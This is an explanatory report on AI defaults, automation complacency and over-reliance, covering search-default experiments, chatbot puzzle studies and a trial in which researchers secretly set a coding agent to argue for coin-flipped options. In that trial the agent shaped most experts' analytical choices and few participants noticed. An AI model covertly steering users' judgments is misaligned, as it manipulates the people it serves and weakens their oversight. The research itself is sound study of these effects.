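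When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their data for bias, one method suggested that large effects were missing and raised the estimate to 0.80. They warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Evidence that is harder to report selectively is more reassuring. Madrian and Shea found a gap of 37 percentage points in a company's own records, which is hard to attribute to chance. A field experiment on search engines, with an analysis plan registered in advance, also found a large effect.

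### How long the effect lasts

A default can be very sticky and still make only a modest difference to how someone's life turns out. Automatic enrolment, for example, keeps people in pension plans for years but adds less to their savings than the early figures suggest. Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American retirement plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income. The effect is small because people who aren't enrolled automatically gradually sign up themselves, and many who are enrolled automatically later change jobs and withdraw the money.

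Search is a closer comparison with an AI assistant than pensions are, because people use a search engine many times a day and most rarely think about their pension. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches until two months after the first survey. About 96% of them mainly used Google.

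Some of these Google users were offered $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days they got no instructions, so Bing stayed the default unless they changed it back. Bing's share of their searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and still 46% after two months.

They may have kept Bing out of inertia or because they found they liked it. In the exit survey, 42% of those still using it said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much trouble, and 38% said they preferred it. Another group, which helps separate the two explanations, received a payment, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a default with no money at stake. A third of those who had switched chose to keep Bing. Asked why, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

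Comparing the two groups gives a rough measure of inertia. After two months, Bing had 46% of searches among the people who never had to choose again, and 35% among those who did. This 11-point gap probably understates inertia, because the people who chose again had agreed to two weeks of Bing rather than two days. They presumably minded it less, and they had longer to get used to it. Allcott and colleagues estimate from their model that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, and that the effort of changing the setting hardly matters.

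It is harder to call a learned preference a loss of agency. A Google user who discovers that she likes Bing has gained information she would not have looked for. But the same process favours the default product, because people don't learn about products they never try. Most Google users had never given Bing a chance, and with Google as the default they didn't have to. Before the experiment, they expected Bing's results to be almost as bad as they later found a version of Bing with the links in reverse order.

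The participants were paid survey-takers who were richer and better educated than most Americans, and perhaps unusually willing to change their habits for $10. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. Microsoft supplied search data. Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft's research arm, and another has done litigation consulting for Google.

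### Asking people to choose, and telling them about the default

As a possible remedy, Allcott and colleagues removed the preset for another group and made them choose a search engine. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Bing, while 14% of existing Bing users moved to Google, so a choice screen on every device might even increase Google's share. The researchers then used their model to simulate several policies for the American desktop market, where they put Bing's share at 11%.

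| Simulated policy | Change in Bing's share | Change in benefit to users, per person per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 points | −$73 |
| Bing as the default at first, choice screen later | +15 points | About zero |
| No inattention, switching costs or false beliefs about quality | +13 points | +$6 |

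A choice screen lets people decide which search engine to use but doesn't teach them about the alternatives, so they choose the one they have used for years over one they have wrong ideas about. Making Bing the default everywhere would shift far more searches, but would leave many people with an engine they dislike. In a model, a trial of Bing followed by a choice does better, because people learn about Bing and still decide for themselves. Nobody has tested this policy in a real market.

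Evidence from Europe is mixed. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the large platforms it calls gatekeepers to show choice screens. The European Commission's *DMA Review* reports that smaller browsers and search engines, including Ecosia and DuckDuckGo, gained users after the screens appeared, but it relies partly on those companies' own accounts. Allcott and colleagues cite a separate study that found only small effects from the European screen.

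People respond much more strongly when a screen concerns something they already have a view on. Gatekeepers must now ask before they combine a person's data across services. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that more than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and in some cases up to 90% do. Most of them could decide whether they wanted a company to pool their data without trying a product first. The screen's wording and layout also affect the answer, as the document acknowledges, so some refusals may reflect the design.

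Telling people about a default does not seem to weaken it. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, 88% of them about defaults. If anything, nudges that came with an explanation worked better than hidden ones. An explanation may prompt people to choose actively, but it may also make the preset sound more like advice. The apparent advantage disappeared when Bruns and colleagues kept only studies that included a group with no nudge, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. These results give reason to doubt that a notice saying "we chose this assistant for you" would weaken the default's influence, but they don't show what effect it would have on a phone that someone uses every day.

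### What changes when the default is an AI

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent of the Bing experiment with AI assistants, so most claims about their defaults are inferred from research on older kinds of defaults. Examples of AI defaults are easy to find. About 60% of Europeans with a mobile phone use Android. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes key Android features, such as waking an assistant by voice or letting it act inside other apps, as almost exclusively available to Google's Gemini. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that people can now make ChatGPT's search function their browser's default. Google also builds Gemini into Docs and Gmail, where office workers may come across it in a document they opened for another reason.

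These presets could be weaker than the search evidence suggests. Google users in the experiment did about 98% of their searches on Google, whereas some people, like Teddy the salesman, switch between chatbots depending on the task. Someone with a rival's app on the home screen is less affected by which assistant the side button opens.

The search engine experiment could also understate the power of default AI assistants, because assistants can remember their users. A search engine works nearly as well for a new user as for an old one, which may be why switching costs were negligible in the experiment. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both introduced memory of past conversations in many countries, and it stayed on unless the user turned it off. After two years, an assistant may have a record of someone's job, illnesses and family quarrels, while a rival starts with nothing, so the user has a real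 reason to feel that the default assistant is already theirs.

It is unknown how many people would turn memory on if they had to choose. The refusals to let gatekeepers combine data suggest that many would not. But memory visibly benefits the user, while combining data across services often mainly helps the company, so refusals of memory could be much rarer.

There is some evidence of how people behave when AI answers appear above search results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary link in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. This was not an experiment, and the summaries may not explain the whole difference, because the questions that produce them may be ones a short answer can settle. *An engine not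 a camera* (2024), an experiment on Google and Bing, found that a link's position affects how often people click on it, especially when there are many candidate results. It is reasonable to expect a written answer at the top to have at least as much influence, since reading it takes less effort than opening a page, but the experiment tested only ordinary links.

Click data, like counts of chatbot messages, do not show whether people who stop at the summary have just saved a click or have adopted one account without seeing that others existed.

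### What courts and regulators have done

In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default. By then Google was spending about $26 billion a year on such contracts. The remedies Judge Amit Mehta announced in September 2025 also cover AI. They bar Google from exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, but still let it pay to be the default. A later order limits those deals to one year. A phone manufacturer can therefore still sell Google the assistant's place on the side button for a year at a time, but it must be free to offer rivals too.

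Critics consider this too weak. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the courts found Google had broken the law and then let it keep its competitive weapons. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side. Antitrust enforcers have asked an appeals court to stop Google sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue in their brief that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of past misconduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google is appealing too, and the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

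A ban on payments for default placement would change which search engine people use only if phone manufacturers then chose a different default. Many might keep Google, because most of their customers say they prefer it.

The EU has no choice screen for AI assistants. The Digital Markets Act can cover virtual assistants, and if the European Commission designated a gatekeeper's assistant, the gatekeeper would have to offer users a choice of rivals. But the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 designated services, none of them a virtual assistant. The Commission plans to assess whether to designate some AI services. In August 2026 it placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and independent audits of ChatGPT's search function but does not give people a choice of default.

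For now, the Commission is focused on giving rival assistants the same access as Gemini. A July 2026 decision requires Google to open 11 Android features to them by August 2027, whether or not they are the default. Manufacturers may still choose the default apps and charge for default placement. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, a legal commentary, finds that the final decision gives Google back some of the control the draft had removed.

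A second decision requires Google to share search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search, from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The American evidence suggests this will do little by itself. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, too small a change for most people to notice.

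The Android decision also requires that, by August 2028, phones be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once. This less prominent requirement may matter more, because people could then try a rival in the kitchen or the car without giving up the assistant that came with the phone. In the Bing experiment, trying the alternative changed people's minds.

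## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

A default determines which assistant answers a question, but the person who asked can still check the answer before acting on it. If people always checked, an AI's mistakes would mostly just waste their time. Research on automation, which began with industrial plants and aircraft, suggests that people check a system less as it proves more reliable.

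Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it is usually reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem the system didn't flag (an error of omission). Suppose an accountant uses software that flags suspicious invoices. If she pays a bill twice because the software didn't flag the duplicate, she makes an error of omission. If she rejects a genuine invoice because the software flagged it, even though the signed contract is on her desk, she makes an error of commission.

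### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automated plants are hard to supervise. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for faults. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

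She also saw a problem that better concentration would not solve. A firm installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. He can't follow its calculations as they happen, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If his judgment wasn't good enough to run the plant, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer. The hiring manager was in much the same position, because she could not judge the ranking she accepted.

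Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine detected malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability was constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, whatever the routine's reliability.

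So the people who missed malfunctions were busy with other tasks and had stopped expecting surprises from the routine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reached a similar conclusion in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Most office work also involves competing tasks, so a manager who approves a shortlist between two phone calls is more like the pilots who had three tasks than those who had one.

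Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the drop reflects the loss of correct help, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading. Still, many of the radiologists evidently accepted wrong suggestions for mammograms they could have rated correctly themselves.

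### When checking is not worth the time

Stopping can be sensible. Suppose a clerk uses an AI to fill in customs forms. Checking a form takes her 2 minutes, and fixing an error she missed takes 100 minutes. If the AI gets a share *p* of the forms wrong, checking saves her an average of 100*p* minutes per form, so it saves more time than it takes only if *p* is above 2%.

The table assumes that she handles 1,000 forms, catches every error when she checks, and always takes the cheaper course.

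| AI's error rate | What she does | Errors that get through | Minutes spent on checks and errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Checks every form | 0 | 2,000 |
| 3% | Checks every form | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1.9% | Checks none | 19 | 1,900 |
| 1% | Checks none | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | Checks none | 1 | 100 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the number of uncaught errors rises from none to ten, but the total cost halves. Someone who counted only the uncaught errors would conclude that the better AI had made things worse. The clerk could reply that she had thought about whether to check and had better things to do, which is hard to describe as losing control of her work.

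The case for checking is weaker still if she misses some errors. If she catches only half of them, a check saves her half as much, and the threshold rises to 4%. The vigilance studies suggest that people catch a smaller share as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, checking a thousand outputs would take her 2,000 minutes and catch at most one error. If a rule required her to check them all, she might well sign off on them with very little checking.

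In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, and in some cases their combined output is worse with a very good AI than with a mediocre one. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and did worse than those with the poorer AI. The clerk's figures cannot produce this result, because she always takes the cheaper option, whereas the recruiters apparently stopped contributing when their own judgment could still have improved the results.

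### Where the calculation fails

The clerk needs to know the AI's error rate, and she can learn it only by checking. She learns little from ten correct forms in a row, since an AI with a 5% error rate would get ten in a row right about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, she would have to check about 149 forms and find no errors (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). Even then, the rate may change when the vendor updates the model or a customer sends an unusual shipment.

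This makes the trust of Dratsch's radiologists look more reasonable. An AI that errs 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting its first ten suggestions right. The experimenters had arranged the cases to build trust, so the radiologists had good evidence that the system was better than it turned out to be.

Rare, severe errors cause a different problem. Suppose that one form in 10,000 contains an error that strands a shipload of food and wastes 100,000 minutes. That averages 10 minutes per form, so a 2-minute check that would catch the error is well worth making. But a clerk who handles 1,000 forms has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. She will probably conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time and never find out that she was wrong.

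The calculation also assumes that the clerk bears the full loss from her own mistakes. If a customer bears 90 of the 100 minutes, each missed error takes only 10 minutes of her time, so checking is worthwhile for her only if the error rate is above 20%. Between 2% and 20%, she will skip checks that would be worth making if she counted everyone's time. Hiring is an extreme case. If the thirtieth applicant was better than the fifth, the thirtieth lost a job, but the manager still got a good supervisor and never learned of the mistake. Conversely, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may check more than the patient's interests require.

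### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people treat a chatbot's answers to short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone. The others could open a ChatGPT window, where hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They opened it for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

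People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Chatbot users were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means strategically handing over a task, as with a calculator.

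The 79.8% figure overstates how far the chatbot changed people's answers. Its wrong answer was the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would probably have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. People opened the chat for only 53% of these puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points where people consulted it.

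On average, people did better with the chatbot than alone, even though it was wrong half the time. The mean of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, which is 5 points higher than the score for working alone. On these figures, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, and current assistants do far better than that on short puzzles. Trusting it may therefore have been a good habit that the experimenters exploited. But some people were much more prone to follow wrong answers than others. The odds of following one were about 3.5 times as high for a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher.

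In a second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% of puzzles right when its answers were correct, but only 12.1% when they were wrong. Rushed people therefore have the most to gain from a good assistant, but are badly placed to notice its mistakes.

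Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they admitted not knowing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. In the first four experiments, people with access to AI chose whether to ask it. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results. In the last three experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

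| Experiment | People | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined, with AI | Declined, with AI and money at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | not tested |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | not tested |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%, so the AI must have displaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

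People with the AI went wrong by overestimating how likely they were to be correct. A correct answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so it paid to answer whenever one was more than 50% sure. They put their confidence at about 74, so answering was the right choice by their own estimate. The results of experiment 3 imply that they lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, a large loss for this experiment, while people without the AI lost about 3.

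Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions because their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. They argue that following it therefore cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't quite follow, because the participants did not know that it was unreliable, and someone who has found chatbots right about most things has some reason to expect a right answer about a film. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 were often right on these questions, although every model the researchers tried failed on the hardest one. The experiments show that people readily pass on an AI's answer to a question it is unlikely to know, but not how often AI leaves people worse informed in ordinary use. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right. People with such an AI should say "I don't know" less often, because they have a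 good way of finding out.

Both teams also used questions with a single correct answer, so their results are weak evidence about deference when no answer is clearly right.

### People also ignore good advice

Decades of research have found that people also neglect useful automation. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call this "disuse" and call overreliance "misuse". False alarms often cause disuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, a reaction now known as algorithm aversion.

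Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (*d* = −0.21). They think this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. According to MIT Sloan's summary, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Qin and colleagues found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales.

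In medicine, some doctors seem to gain too little from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well by itself. A clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for the opposite problem, doctors copying a chatbot. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they checked its work, since a doctor who trusted an accurate chatbot might write the same notes.

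Researchers who study aversion often ask people whether they want advice from a machine, whereas in the experiments with chatbots the answer was one click away or already on the screen. A person may well prefer a human adviser and still accept the AI's answer because looking further takes effort. The doctors also had training, their own methods and a patient in front of them, while Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had only a faint memory of a cartoon.

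Some people keep relying on an AI after it fails them. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports focus groups with software engineering students, some of whom relied on AI even more when they got stuck. One called the AI a "gaslighter" because it was so confident when it was wrong. Some also felt ashamed of their reliance, and the researchers think this left them with less reason to break it. Focus groups cannot show how common this is, but these suggest that a bad experience doesn't always make people start checking again.

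### What makes people check

Rewards and feedback together have a substantial effect on how often people reject wrong advice. In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Since the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

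Even so, the chatbot's wrong answers did not become less harmful. People given rewards and feedback tried harder at everything. On one puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, they got 64.2% right, compared with 42.4% in the control group. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, the scores were 45.5% and 30.7%, respectively. A faulty chatbot therefore lowered scores by about 19 points with rewards and feedback, and by about 12 without.

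Money alone had a smaller effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' work. In experiment 3, it reduced the average number of times people asked the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. The sums were very small, and larger ones might have more effect. Earlier research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people make fewer errors of commission when they are accountable for accuracy. But incentives and accountability both require someone to find out later whether the decision was right, which rarely happens in hiring.

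Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they accept an answer. The simplest is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes evidence that this reduces overreliance. In one of the main experiments, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people nutrition problems and tried several forcing designs, including a delay before the AI's suggestion appeared. Taken together, the designs led to less overreliance than simply explaining the suggestion. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for any company that wants customers to enjoy its product.

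Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. If the clerk filled in every form herself first, she would hardly need the AI. The method makes more sense for a few important decisions. The hiring manager, for instance, could have listed what the job required before the assistant drafted the advertisement, and then checked "five years of experience" against her list.

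Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Anyone can check an AI's route through a maze by following the line it draws, but a reader given plausible reasons for preferring one job applicant has to trust them or open the application. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

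The clerk's calculation supports the same conclusion. If the software showed each entry next to the invoice line it came from, she might check a form in 12 seconds, and checking would then be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.2%. This display would probably encourage more checking than a warning that AI can make mistakes, because a warning changes neither the time a check takes nor the consequences of an error.

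People can also take back some of the work. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that handing control back to the operator from time to time prevents complacency. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep them alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers could lose trust in a system for the same reason if their employer planted errors to test them.

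The clerk could take back some of the work by checking one form in twenty, chosen at random. This would take her 100 minutes per thousand forms. If she found no errors in the 150 forms she checked out of the first 3,000, she could be about 95% confident that the AI's error rate was below 2%. She would still have only a one-in-twenty chance of catching the form whose error strands the shipload of food, so it would make sense to also check every form for a large or perishable cargo.

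## When an AI agent does the work, who makes the judgment calls?

Shaw and Nave could count how often people accepted a chatbot's wrong answer because their puzzles had correct answers. Much professional work has no single correct answer. One analyst might measure a farm's harvest per hectare and another per dollar of costs, and they could reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. If an analyst goes along with the measure an AI agent suggests, checking her work for errors won't reveal that she deferred to it.

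Agreement doesn't show it either, since she may have preferred that measure all along. One way to find out is to randomly vary what the agent prefers and see whether people's choices change with it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a trial of this kind in October 2026. Two of the three work at Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested, and the third belongs to its fellows programme. Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

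### A coin flip sets the agent's preference

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of measures such as a new drug or a subsidy. They worked with the agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service. About 40% of members had joined, and the board had to decide whether to extend or end the service. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4% but had not defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each participant had to make five decisions.

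| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Harvest per hectare | Harvest per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |
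| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

The four analytical decisions mattered because each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate starts at 3.5% and each decision adds or subtracts one point. Of the 16 possible combinations, five give 5.5% or more, five give 1.5% or less, and six give 3.5%. So an analyst could honestly defend either policy without miscalculating anything.

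### What the coin settled

On the analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, people would have made the same choice whatever the agent preferred, and the agent happened to agree with them half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement.

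The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points. If the lean had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.069), so the result misses the usual 5% standard. The trial also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and even less certain (*p* = 0.110). With 50 people, the trial is too small to show whether these effects are substantial or absent.

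The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier steps. The way it leaned on the four analytical decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So anyone who wanted to steer the board might do better to influence the choice of measure than to argue about the policy. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, though, so the exact figure needs to be checked with new participants.

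Most participants didn't have a view for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77% of the decisions. On 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

When participants had taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. This was 53 points more than when the agent agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. The 60% figure is less certain than the 86% because it may rest on few decisions. Fifty people made 200 analytical decisions, but they took a side before the agent spoke in at most about 46 of them. If only those count, the agent would have disagreed on roughly half.

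### Whether they noticed

After the task, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, participants who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, and nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance.

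Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so the figures don't support 新智元's comparison of the agent to the thieves in the film *Inception*, who plant an idea in a man's mind while he sleeps. They had to justify their choices, and a good reason for measuring harvests per hectare has to do with farming, not with who suggested it. An economist who learned a method from her supervisor doesn't usually name him when she defends it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they just went along.

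People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, relied on those prices as heavily as the students did. The students admitted it, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. So the low rate of mentions in the AI trial is weak evidence that people overlook AI's influence in some new way, but better evidence that a board reading such explanations couldn't tell which judgments had come from the AI agent.

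### How far the result reaches

The agent in the trial had instructions to take a side on every decision, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An ordinary agent might explain this more often. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Just under a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. Someone who had advised farmers for a decade might have had firm views on hectares and costs before seeing the agent's recommendations, and might have defended them more strongly if real farms had depended on the answer.

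IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that how much people followed the agent did not reliably vary with their experience, education or trust in AI. Expertise may still give some protection, because the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate difference in a group of 50 who mostly did what the agent suggested.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration can let early results influence the choice of analysis, which would be a serious concern for a borderline finding. It matters much less for the 86% figure, because the coin flips were random and no reasonable analysis would produce so large a gap if there were no real effect.

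Deciding what to compare the 86% with is harder. All four effects in the registered plan concern the agent's lean, so they don't show whether an AI influences experts more than a human colleague would. A capable co-worker who wrote all the code and gave her opinion first might get her way just as often.

### Better analyses, with someone else's assumptions

Participants may have had good reason to go along with the agent if it did the work well. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and in 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

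These percentages correspond to six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Chance alone would produce such a bad result in the smaller group less than one time in a thousand. But the 11 chose to work without the agent. People who turn down a coding agent may write less code or care less about finishing quickly, and the comparison can't separate such differences from the agent's effect. The agent probably produced some of the gain, since writing working code is what these agents do best, but how much is unknown.

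An analysis can contain fewer mistakes and still reflect less of the analyst's own judgment. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a commentary on the trial, data scientist Turner (2026) worries about work that looks sound but depends on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for errors will approve such work because it contains none. The hiring manager's requirement of five years' experience would have passed the same review.

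### Who plans and who executes

Data from ordinary use suggest that people make the important decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

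Users' knowledge also affected how sessions ended. On similar tasks, apparent novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. Knowledgeable people therefore seem to contribute something the agent doesn't supply. They also hand over more work at a time. An expert's instruction led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's.

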